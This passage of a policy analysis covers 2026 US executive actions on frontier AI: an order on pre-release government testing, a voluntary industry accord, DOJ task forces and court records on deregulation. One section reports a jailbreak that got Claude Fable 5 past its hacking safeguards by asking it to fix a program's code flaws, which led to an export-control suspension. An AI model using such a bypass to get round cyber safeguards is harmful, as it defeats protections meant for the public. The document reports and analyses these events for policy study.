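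Such a head start does not last. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) points out that other developers will build systems with similar abilities, and that not all of them will restrict access. The government therefore had a reason to find out early which new models had these abilities, and to repair its own systems before attackers got hold of one.

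On May 4 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an order to set up a working group that could oversee the testing of powerful AI systems before release. *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026) is a statement for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI. In it, Hardin called Mythos a "wakeup call" and said the plan could be a significant change of course.

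### The signing that Trump called off

The White House planned a signing for Thursday, May 21, and invited top AI executives, but Trump called it off. Arnold & Porter write that he reportedly feared the order would hold American companies back in competing with Chinese ones. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reported that the cancellation came after David Sacks got involved. Sacks had left his job as White House AI adviser but still advised the president from outside. Trump was also not keen on the draft.

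Trump signed a revised order twelve days later, on June 2. Axios, citing a person familiar with the talks, reports that Sacks secured a 30-day limit on government testing, kept the scheme voluntary when some officials wanted it to be mandatory, and confined it to advanced models. He and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pushed for a clause against mandatory licensing. Sacks discussed the order with Trump and White House staff on June 1. Some people in the industry thought the negotiations were still going on when Trump signed it.

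Accounts differ on how much the text changed. Axios describes the May draft as stricter, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls it nearly identical. Arnold & Porter report that the testing period fell from 90 days to 30 but that the core design, including classified government review, remained. They also say the May draft would have "asked" developers to share their models. If so, the officials who wanted a mandatory scheme had probably lost that argument before May 21.

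A shorter period gives government testers a third of the time to find a dangerous ability. But the scheme is voluntary, and a shorter period may persuade more companies to take part, because three months is a long time to hold back a product while competitors release new models. The order gives no reason for the 30-day period.

### What the June order asks of developers

Trump opened Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), by crediting deregulation for the growth of American AI. He then wrote that advanced AI raises new national security concerns that agencies need to deal with together.

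Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a system for the most capable models. The group included the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret government systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian ones. The system was to work in four steps:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
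2. They set a threshold on those tests, and the NSA's director decides which models exceed it. Each of these becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, who receive the model before everyone else.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before a public launch. While still building a model, a developer can also ask whether it is likely to be covered.

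The order contains no number or list that would let an outsider work out which models it covers. Secrecy has some advantages, since a published test would show foreign governments what American officials can detect, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. But it also means nobody outside the process can tell whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly or applied it equally to rival companies.

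Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A company whose model the NSA designates as covered can refuse to share it and still release it the same day. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the order sets no penalty for refusing, but that a company that does not take part may find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as a trusted partner.

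In the rest of the order, Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives on defending civilian agencies' computer systems. The Treasury had the same time to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would check newly found software flaws and decide which to repair first. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws.

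Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it but had criticisms.

### Compared with the reporting duty of 2023

The June order restored some of what the government lost when Trump revoked the reporting duty in January 2025, but in a different form:

| | 2023 reporting duty | June 2026 order |
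|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes | No |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability |
| Dangers considered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and others | Cyberattacks |
| What the government receives | Training plans, security measures, ownership of the weights, the developer's own test results | Access to the model itself |
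| When | Before and during training, as well as after tests | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Large computing clusters | Owners report location and power | Not covered |
| Lead agency | Commerce Department | NSA, for deciding which models are covered |
| Can the government stop a release? | No | No |

The new system is better designed in two respects. Officials can run their own tests instead of trusting a developer's account of its results, whereas section 4.2 of the 2023 order never gave them access to the model. Testing for an ability is also more direct than counting the computing operations used in training, because a developer with better methods may build a dangerous model with less computing. Whether the old duty would have covered Mythos depends on how much computing Anthropic used to train it.

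The old duty was stronger in other ways. It required companies to disclose worrying test results and to tell the government about large training runs while they were still planned. Under the June order, the government may not learn of a model until launch day if its developer avoids the process. The new tests also omit biological weapons, which Commerce cited in 2024 as a main reason for wanting reports.

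Levi and colleagues see a closer precedent in the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from leading developers in 2023, before the reporting duty existed. The developers promised to test their systems for safety and security before releasing them to the public. In effect, Trump revived the voluntary part of Biden's policy, with more emphasis on national security, but not the compulsory part.

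### The Fable 5 restriction

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model. Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked help with certain hacking tasks so that the company could offer it to the public. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos 5 and offered that model to fewer customers.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found what they thought was a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* reports that Amazon's chief executive took the matter to White House officials. At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban covered foreigners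 living in the United States and its own foreign employees.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening. It presumably had no quick way to check each user's nationality, and many people reach its models through other companies' software. Steptoe observed that the restriction on foreigners therefore cut off Americans too, and left firms that had built their work around Fable without it for an unknown period.

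The Commerce Department had used its power to control exports for national security, which rests mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This power reaches people inside the United States because the export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country. Commerce could act by letter because Congress exempted most decisions under the act from the usual requirements for public comment and from most court challenges under the Administrative Procedure Act. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the action as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

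Trump had ruled out mandatory licensing ten days earlier, but only in section 3 of the June order. Section 5 preserved agencies' existing legal powers, including export control.

Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. It said the letter gave no details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. As the company understood it, the jailbreak involved asking Fable to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the model had identified a few minor, known flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer could release anything new if the government recalled every model with a weakness this narrow.

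Anthropic had a commercial interest in downplaying the problem, and without the government's evidence it is hard to judge who was right. But the request Anthropic describes shows why such safeguards are hard to build. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so a safeguard that refused all such requests would also block the people who maintain the software.

The episode also raises doubts about how much testing before release can achieve. Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, for thousands of hours in total. The US government still acted three days after release. Either the tests missed the problem or officials later took it more seriously than the testers had.

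The restriction ended through negotiation. On June 26 the government told Anthropic it could supply Mythos 5 to selected government organisations, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that the talks had made progress. Fable 5 later became available again. No court appears to have ruled on the directive, so it is unclear whether judges would accept that a company "exports" a model when foreign customers receive its answers but the weights stay on the company's servers.

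Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe models under "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company was already in a wider dispute with the administration, and Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, called the directive a major escalation. The dispute does not prove that politics influenced the decision, but the government gave the company no detailed written reasons, which makes that suspicion harder to answer.

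### A framework that companies could read and the public could not

On August 4, three days after the June order's deadline, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House and agreed to the voluntary framework. The administration decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on sources and press reports.

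The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies may submit a model for up to 30 days and should do so as close to launch as possible. Officials from several parts of the administration then review it.

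During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access and limit its own employees' use. These measures go further than the published order. Companies often use a new model internally before they release it, and earlier proposals for oversight tended to overlook the risks of that period.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. Their developers avoid a possible 30-day delay, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". This would also exclude the Chinese open-weight models that most worry U.S. officials, although a voluntary American scheme would have little influence over their developers anyway.

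Advocates of both stricter and lighter rules criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has pushed for enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to become more burdensome than Biden's policy. Lori Trahan, co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency, rather than the national security agencies, to do the work in public view.

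The June order lets developers refuse to show officials their models, so Thierer is legally wrong to call it licensing. But the companies at the August meeting had seen the government take a rival's newest models off the market in one evening. A developer that wants to avoid a similar letter has good reason to show officials its model first.

### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed an accord at the White House titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the accord came after technology executives suggested that the industry slow frontier development or risk losing control. Trump also signed an order that day directing federal agencies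 to call AI "Super Intelligence".

Each company promised four layers of control over its frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
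- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

The accord covers more dangers than the June order does, and it applies during training as well as after release. But the auditor checks whether the controls work "as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass as long as they worked as designed.

The signatories called the accord "morally binding". Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legal duties, though it left open the possibility of Congress later writing the commitments into law. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

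In early October Trump named the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to run the policy. They were Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who had cancelled the Rytr order (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The group adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and they agreed on the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" have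 its board committee hold a first compliance review.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and the public might not learn for a long time whether its controls are any good. The new Illinois law on frontier AI also calls for an independent auditor, but Illinois can enforce its requirement.

### The Justice Department merges two task forces

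The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. Its job is to coordinate cases against foreign states, criminal gangs and others who misuse AI, and to be the department's main link to the White House group.

The Justice Department's new AI task force also takes over the AI Litigation Task Force, which challenges state AI laws. Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered the merger in an internal memo of October 13, according to a Nextgov report cited in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same group now handles both the challenges to state laws and the prosecution of AI crime.

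The two jobs are legally compatible, because prosecuting a fraudster who uses AI does not require a state to regulate AI developers, but they move policy in different directions. The Department of Justice memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which created the older unit, quoted Trump's view that AI companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation". Stephen Weiss, who leads the merged group with Stanley Woodward, has said the department will also push companies to keep tight controls on their AI.

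On December 3, the day the White House group agreed its deadlines, the Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. Weiss said that companies should limit AI agents' authority, monitor the agents' effects in real time and welcome independent testing. Prosecutors commonly consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges or what settlement to accept. Ignoring the guidance is not an offence, but it could therefore count against a company under investigation.

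### Which of the measures bind

Of all these measures, only the Fable 5 directive placed a new legal duty on an AI company:

| Measure | Who is legally bound | Effect on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| June order: cybersecurity tasks | Federal agencies | None directly |
| June order: access to frontier models | Agencies, which had to design the scheme | Voluntary |
| Fable 5 directive | Anthropic | Had to cut off foreign nationals at once |
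| White House Accord and its deadlines | Nobody | Public promises |
| Justice Department guidance | None of the companies; it guides prosecutors | May affect how prosecutors treat a company under investigation |

A public promise can have some legal weight. If a company falsely told customers that an outside auditor had checked its controls, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. Missing the December deadline would be much harder to punish, especially because Ferguson leads the FTC and also co-leads, with Clayton, the group trying to keep the companies' cooperation.

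### Speed and the president's advisers

The events of April to June arguably make a good case for fast executive action. Mythos showed that AI models had become much more useful to hackers, and within about two months a president who had opposed federal oversight set up a form of it. Agencies had 30 or 60 days for most of their tasks. Officials restricted Fable 5 within three days of its launch because they believed it was dangerous. No committee of Congress could have done that, and if the danger had been as serious as they feared, a law passed the following year would have been too late.

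The cancelled signing supports a less favourable reading. An adviser who no longer worked in the White House helped stop an order that was ready for signature, and over the next twelve days the testing period shrank from 90 days to 30. An agency that had proposed 90 days in a regulation would have had to take public comments and explain the change. Members of Congress who wanted to weaken a bill on the floor would normally have had to offer an amendment, which other members could oppose. The public learned of Sacks's part in the June order from anonymous sources.

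Both readings are accurate, but the second has a limit. The shorter period affects only companies that volunteer, so it probably weakened the order less than making the whole scheme voluntary did. The available accounts do not show that the scheme was made voluntary after May 21. The advisers' influence matters more for what happens next, because the president can change the scheme again without Congress. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the new task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Companies that hire auditors this month cannot know which faction will decide how the auditors' findings are used.

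## How fast each action took legal effect, and in which direction

The Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 bound Anthropic the evening it arrived. Six months earlier, Trump had signed an instruction to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, but no state has lost that money yet.

The table compares the seven cases. The 2026 return to oversight has two rows because the June order and the Fable 5 directive worked so differently. The last column shows the number of days from signature, by the president or the official using the power, to the first day someone outside the federal government gained or lost a legal duty. Creating a task force or publishing a draft does not count. The figures run to December 5, 2026.

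| Action | Aim | Whose rule or decision it targeted | Legal power | Days to first binding effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order: reports from AI developers | Tighten | No existing rule | Defense Production Act | 88 |
| January 2025: revocation of the 2023 order | Loosen | An earlier president's order | President's power over executive orders | 0 |
| May 2025: order to keep the Campbell coal plant open | Mixed | A closure that Michigan's regulator had approved | Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | 0 |
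| December 2025 order: AI Litigation Task Force | Loosen | State AI laws | Lawsuits in federal court | 137, with Colorado's agreement (29 to create the Task Force, 134 to the first federal intervention) |
| December 2025 order: broadband condition | Loosen | State AI laws | BEAD statute (disputed) | None after 359 |
| December 2025 order: FTC and FCC preemption | Loosen | State AI laws | FTC Act (disputed); none named for the FCC | None; FTC draft after 202, no FCC proceeding |
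| June 2026 order: access to frontier models | Tighten | No existing rule | President's direction of agencies | None for developers; voluntary framework after 63 |
| June 2026: Fable 5 directive | Tighten | A product already on sale | Export Control Reform Act | 0 |

For the Campbell plant order, the count starts on the day Energy Secretary Wright signed it, 123 days after Trump declared an energy emergency. The order is hard to classify as loosening or tightening the rules, because it put a new duty on the plant's owner but also shielded the company from pollution penalties.

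### Legal power mattered more than direction

Three actions took effect on the day they were signed. One loosened federal rules, one tightened them, and one did some of each. The actions that have bound nobody include attempts to weaken state laws and an attempt to restore oversight of frontier models. Whether a president wanted more or less regulation was therefore not much help in predicting how soon an action would take effect.

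How fast an action took legal effect seems to have depended on whose rule the president wanted to change and whether Congress had already supplied the power to change it. Trump could revoke Biden's order on his own, and Wright and the Commerce Department each had a statute that let them give orders to a named company. The December 2025 order targeted state laws, which Congress had not clearly given any federal agency the power to override.

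The table cannot fully test this explanation, because every action against state law in it was meant to loosen regulation. It doesn't show whether a president who wanted stricter rules would have been just as slow to override state law. The law suggests so, because if a state shielded AI developers from lawsuits, a president would also need an act of Congress, or an agency with authority from Congress, to remove the shield.

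### Cases that fit less well

The 2023 reporting duty took 88 days to take legal effect, even though a statute already authorized it and it displaced no existing rule. A duty that applies to a whole class of companies takes some time to design. The Fable 5 letter, by contrast, concerned one company and two models that officials already knew about.

The broadband notice and the FTC statement are late. Weak legal authority explains why they might not bind anyone, but not the delay. Agencies can issue such documents without public comment, so the delay more likely comes from the difficulty of finding a legal theory that would survive in court, as Axios suggested.

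Under Section 9(c) of the White House text, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company or state cannot sue over a missed deadline. They can sometimes sue when an agency misses a deadline set by statute. In *Tired of Winning*, a study of the first Trump administration's record in court, Davis Noll (2021) describes a case in which the EPA admitted that it had failed to regulate coke ovens as the Clean Air Act required.

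Existing legal power determines how fast a president can act, but presidents and agencies often act more slowly than it allows. The June 2026 order does not test this explanation well, because Trump chose to make access voluntary while the Defense Production Act was still available to him. Ten days later, his administration used a different statute to restrict Fable 5.

Colorado's AI law became unenforceable, at least against xAI, on day 137, although no judge had found a legal flaw in it. The federal government needed the state's consent to achieve this so quickly, and Colorado had its own reason to agree because its legislature was about to replace the law.

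### Repealing an order and repealing a rule

Trump did not have to justify revoking the 2023 order. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the act's requirement of adequate reasons does not apply to him. Repealing a final rule is harder for an agency, mainly because the Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for rescinding a rule.

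In 1977 the Transportation Department required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. It repealed the requirement in 1981, under Ronald Reagan, reasoning that nearly all carmakers would choose automatic belts that owners could detach, so the rule might save few lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court found this reasoning inadequate because the department had earlier concluded that airbags saved lives at a reasonable cost, yet had not considered simply requiring them. The Court held that an agency must justify removing a rule much as it must justify making one, and rejected the government's argument that a repeal deserved the light scrutiny courts give an agency that declines to regulate.

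The department issued a new standard in 1984, which was the one that later defeated the injured driver's claim in *Geier*.

*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) extended the lesson to a policy that had never been a formal rule. In 2012 the department announced in a memo that it would not deport certain people who had arrived illegally as children, and would let them work. About 700,000 people were enrolled when the first Trump administration moved to end the programme in 2017. All parties agreed that the department could end it. But the Court ruled 5 to 4 that the department had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while dropping the other benefits, or the plans people had made in reliance on it. The programme was still running when Trump left office in January 2021.

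These cases allow an agency to change its policy. Under *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the agency must acknowledge the change, stay within its statute and give good reasons, but it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one.

The requirement is hardest to meet when the old rule came with a favourable economic analysis. Davis Noll gives the example of an Obama-era rule limiting smoke from wood heaters, whose net benefits the EPA had estimated at $3 billion to $7 billion. The Trump EPA twice proposed to relax the rule's deadlines but never finished doing so. It would have had to explain why lower costs for manufacturers justified more asthma and more early deaths. An AI reporting rule might have had less of this protection, since the benefit of learning about a dangerous model early is hard to value in dollars.

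Congress can also pass a statute that lets the president act before an agency finishes changing a rule. The Clean Air Act let Trump exempt coal plants from the mercury limits about ten months before the EPA finished repealing them.

A safeguard that exists only in an executive order is easy to lose, whichever party wrote it. A future president could revoke the December 2025 order or the June 2026 one as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's. Creating a duty for private companies is harder than revoking one. Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement by signing a single order, but Biden had needed a statute, an agency and 88 days before any company had to report.

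### What courts did with hurried deregulation

Trump's first administration tried to loosen many finished rules quickly, and it usually lost when someone sued. Davis Noll, then litigation director of the Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University, tracked legal challenges throughout the term to agency actions such as repeals, delays, new rules and guidance. She counted the challenges that ended because a court ruled on whether the agency had followed the law or because the agency withdrew. The government won 65 of the 278 cases, or 23 per cent. Earlier studies covering several decades had found that agencies win about 70 per cent.

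The administration did worse in cases about deregulation, winning 13 of 79. Its success rate was only 6 per cent for delay rules, which postpone the date an earlier rule takes effect. Agencies often issued these rules in a hurry at the start of the term.

The gap between 23 and 70 per cent is probably somewhat too large, because the earlier studies relied on published decisions and could not count cases in which an agency gave up. When Davis Noll excluded those cases, the government's win rate rose to 26 per cent. The 70 per cent figure may also be too high for modern presidents. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2024) reported that win rates had generally declined since the Clinton administration, although Biden's was somewhat higher than Trump's. It also found that most major rules are never challenged, so these percentages don't measure an agency's chances with a typical rule.

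Judges' politics explain part of the government's record in court. It won 16 per cent of decisions by Democratic appointees and 45 per cent of those by Republican appointees. Even 45 per cent is low, since earlier studies found that agencies won roughly two-thirds or more of their cases before judges appointed by the president's party.

Haste does not fully explain the agencies' losses either. Their cumulative win rate reached 25 per cent in spring 2019 and then slipped back to 23, although it should have kept improving with experience if inexperienced officials had simply been rushing. An analysis in Bloomberg Law counted 26 losses in which an agency had failed to meet the requirements for public comment and 78 in which it had not explained itself properly. In the largest group of cases in Davis Noll's study, the agency had gone beyond what its statute allowed, which more time would not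 have fixed.

When agencies did follow the full procedure, it took most of the presidential term. The EPA announced in August 2017 that it was reconsidering Obama's vehicle emissions standards and published the final rollback in April 2020. Lawsuits over that rollback and several other large ones were still pending when Biden took office, so his administration could ask the courts to pause the cases.

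No comparable win rate seems to exist yet for the second term. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) listed 68 cases by November 20, 2025 in which judges had found government conduct "arbitrary and capricious", up from 52 in mid-September. The list includes the Rhode Island ruling on transport grants, but it covers only losses, so it can't be used to calculate a win rate. Legal Planet (2025), an environmental law blog, reported that the administration lost 26 of 27 district court rulings in May 2025, but that figure combines all kinds of disputes and covers only one month.

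The administration has done much better at the Supreme Court. Fox News' *Trump vows to end weaponization during visit to the DOJ* reports a claim by Chad Mizelle, who served in Trump's Justice Department, that the government wins about 90 per cent of its cases there. He appeared to mean emergency requests, in which the justices decide whether a policy can operate while the lawsuit continues. These wins settle little, but they can let a policy that a district judge has blocked take effect again within weeks and stay in effect for years before a final ruling.

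The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) counts 11 emergencies that Trump declared in 2025 and notes that most of the year's unusual uses of presidential power still face legal challenges. Any percentage calculated now would soon be out of date as courts rule on those challenges.

### Leaving a rule unenforced

Davis Noll left out both executive orders that take effect by themselves and individual non-enforcement decisions that courts cannot review. These are among the quickest ways to loosen regulation, so the 23 per cent figure mainly covers slower ones.

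Courts rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against states that used drugs for lethal injection that the agency had not approved for that purpose. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review such decisions, because an agency has to choose how to spend limited staff and money. The Court left open possible exceptions, such as when an agency abandons its legal responsibilities altogether.

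Ending enforcement of a rule can be faster than formally repealing it. In 2025, the Commerce Department gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule 113 days after Trump took office, but didn't formally repeal the firearms export rule until day 253. The diffusion rule remained law, however, so a cautious exporter gained less from the quicker method.

An agency can also delay a rule for years by switching methods each time someone sues. Davis Noll traces this through an Obama-era rule on methane from landfills. In May 2017, a day after states' compliance plans were due, the EPA suspended the rule for 90 days. Environmental groups sued, and the agency withdrew the suspension but did little to carry out the rule. States sued in 2018 and won a court-ordered deadline. The EPA then issued a new rule postponing its duties and asked the court to lift the deadline. The court refused, but an appeals court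 reversed that decision. When Trump left office, the landfill rule was still on hold, though the EPA had never formally repealed it.

Announcing a general policy of non-enforcement is riskier than quietly not enforcing, because opponents can challenge the announced policy. The EPA published such a policy in 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. New York and other states sued in May, and in June the agency said it would end the policy. Its general counsel denied that the lawsuit was the reason.

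An agency can loosen a rule by not enforcing it, but it cannot create a new duty through inaction. Fear of what officials might do can still make companies more careful. The Fable 5 directive probably had this effect, but officials had to act against one company first.

### Uncertainty about state laws

Federal officials do not enforce state laws, so they cannot suspend one by declining to enforce it. In Colorado, enforcement was up to Attorney General Phil Weiser. In an April 24 filing quoted by the law firm Proskauer, he said he did not intend to enforce the state's AI law, "or any legislation replacing or amending" it, until he had finished making rules.

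The pause in enforcement came 17 days before Governor Polis signed the replacement law, but it made no practical difference in that time because the old law would not have applied until June 30. It could matter more in 2027. The new law applies from January 1, and if Weiser is still working on the rules then, companies may have duties that he has said he will not yet enforce. Under the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) order, xAI has 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction, whether those rules implement the old law or a replacement.

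Elsewhere, uncertainty has given companies little legal relief. Before the March deadlines, Baker Botts advised clients to keep complying with state AI laws while working out which duties a federal challenge might remove, and warned that litigation could take months or years. A company that follows this advice has more legal work, because it must meet the state's requirements while preparing for their possible removal. Uncertainty is more useful to a company that has not yet spent money on compliance and can wait.

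State officials can also sue AI companies under laws that do not mention AI. On October 14, 2026, attorneys general in eight states filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI under their states' general bans on unfair and deceptive business practices, according to Zweifel-Keegan. They accused the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. Those lawsuits could continue even if the Commerce Department published its list of state AI laws it considers onerous.

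## Does the argument for executive speed assume stricter oversight?

Set out in steps, the usual argument for letting presidents regulate AI looks like this:

1. AI changes faster than Congress can pass laws.
2. While the law lags, people face harms that better rules would prevent.
3. A president can change the rules sooner than Congress can.
4. Presidents should therefore have broad power to change the rules on AI.

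The first three statements are largely true, though the third holds mainly where Congress has already granted the legal power. The fourth does not follow from them, because a president who can change the rules in a day can make them worse as well as better. The argument also needs the premise that whoever holds the office will move the rules in the direction the technology requires. That could mean stricter rules, if a new ability creates a danger that existing law doesn't cover, or looser ones, if the technology has made an old rule pointless.

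Writers tend to leave this assumption unstated, probably because each has a particular measure in mind. The New Republic urged Biden to put government-paid directors on the boards of AI companies to report on dangers. A president with other priorities could have told the same directors to look for political bias.

Vermeule's argument in *Optimal Abuse of Power* is more careful, because he accepts some abuse for the sake of good policies. By that reasoning, presidents don't have to be right every time, and how often they must be right depends on what they can undo.

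### Reasons to expect the right direction

One reason to trust presidents is that they have better information. The executive branch employs intelligence officers and technical staff, and it can ask companies questions that a member of Congress cannot. The June 2026 order is good evidence for this view. Trump had opposed federal oversight of AI but changed course within about two months of learning what Mythos could do.

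But presidents also decide how much the government knows. In January 2025 Trump ended the duty to report on frontier models without replacing it with another compulsory source of information. Seventeen months later, Amazon told officials about the suspected flaw in Fable 5. The old duty concerned developers' own tests, so it might not have revealed that flaw. Still, Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the government was apparently caught by surprise and had to improvise, using powers not designed for frontier AI and giving Anthropic no due process. He also argues that an agency cannot build technical expertise in days or even months. If so, a president's knowledge in an emergency depends on what earlier presidents and Congresses funded.

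The state regulator and the grid operator that approved the closure of Michigan's Campbell coal plant probably knew more about local supply than the president's officials did.

Elections offer a second reason. Hamilton thought a single executive was safer because the public knows whom to blame, and the 2024 Republican platform gave voters some warning by promising to repeal Biden's AI order. Critics of the argument should admit that this made the January 2025 repeal democratic in one way. But voters choose a president on many issues at once, and a promise made months before an election is made without knowing what AI models will do afterwards. A president who loosens a rule in the first week also doesn't face voters for nearly four years, and a president in a second term can't be reelected.

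Voters also need to see what they are judging, which was hard when the White House kept its August 2026 testing framework private.

The third reason is that a crisis may push even a reluctant president to act. Mythos seems to have done this. But fear can push in more than one direction, as Vermeule (2005) discusses in *Libertarian Panics*.

Civil libertarians often describe American history as a series of security panics, in which a frightened public demands harsh measures against supposed enemies. They attribute these panics to habits of mind such as overrating vivid dangers and copying what other people believe. History News Network's *Libertarian Panics* (2005), a blog post by a former student of Vermeule's, gives the example of parents who worry more about a school shooting than about the much likelier risk that a car will hit their child on the way to school. Vermeule replies that the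 same habits can also convince people that a justified security measure is a plot against their freedom. He thought Americans were in such a panic over the legal changes that followed the September 11 attacks. His former student objected that two American examples are thin support for his claim that panics of this kind occur regularly. The claim about psychology needs fewer examples, since the tendency to overrate vivid dangers isn't limited to one kind of danger.

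Pressure on a president to act can lead to stricter or looser rules. AI policy has at least two vivid dangers, a model that helps attackers break into a bank and China overtaking the United States, and either fear may be well founded. Mythos made the first seem urgent in April 2026, but the second apparently mattered more by May 21, when Trump called off the signing of his own order. Officials also invoked a crisis in the energy emergency, which they used partly to relieve coal plants of pollution limits.

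### When the law lags by being too strict

So far the argument has treated slow law as law that protects people too little. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, gives a wider account of how a new technology unsettles the law. She identifies four kinds of problem:

- The technology may need special laws, to restrict it or to encourage it.
- People may be unsure how existing law applies to it.
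- An existing rule may cover too much or too little once the technology arrives.
- An existing rule may become obsolete, because its original justification no longer holds.

Only some of these call for stricter rules, and radio is an example of the opposite. In the 1920s, stations broadcasting on the same frequency drowned each other out, so after the Radio Act of 1927 the government granted exclusive rights to frequencies. From the 1940s, engineers developed ways for several transmitters to share a frequency without interference. This weakened the main reason for exclusive rights, and regulators eventually opened more of the spectrum to shared use. Bennett Moses thinks the old system at least needed to be reconsidered, although she grants that private ownership might still be best.

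In her railway example, by contrast, the law became stricter. American courts in the nineteenth century generally made railway workers bear the risk of accidents, reasoning that workers were best placed to prevent them. Then inventors produced power brakes and automatic couplers, which only the companies could install. In 1890, only 16,287 of 94,787 new freight cars had train brakes. Congress required the safety equipment in 1893 and took away an important legal defence from companies that operated without it. In both cases, a technical change undermined the facts behind a rule, and deciding whether to tighten or loosen the rule required knowing the facts.

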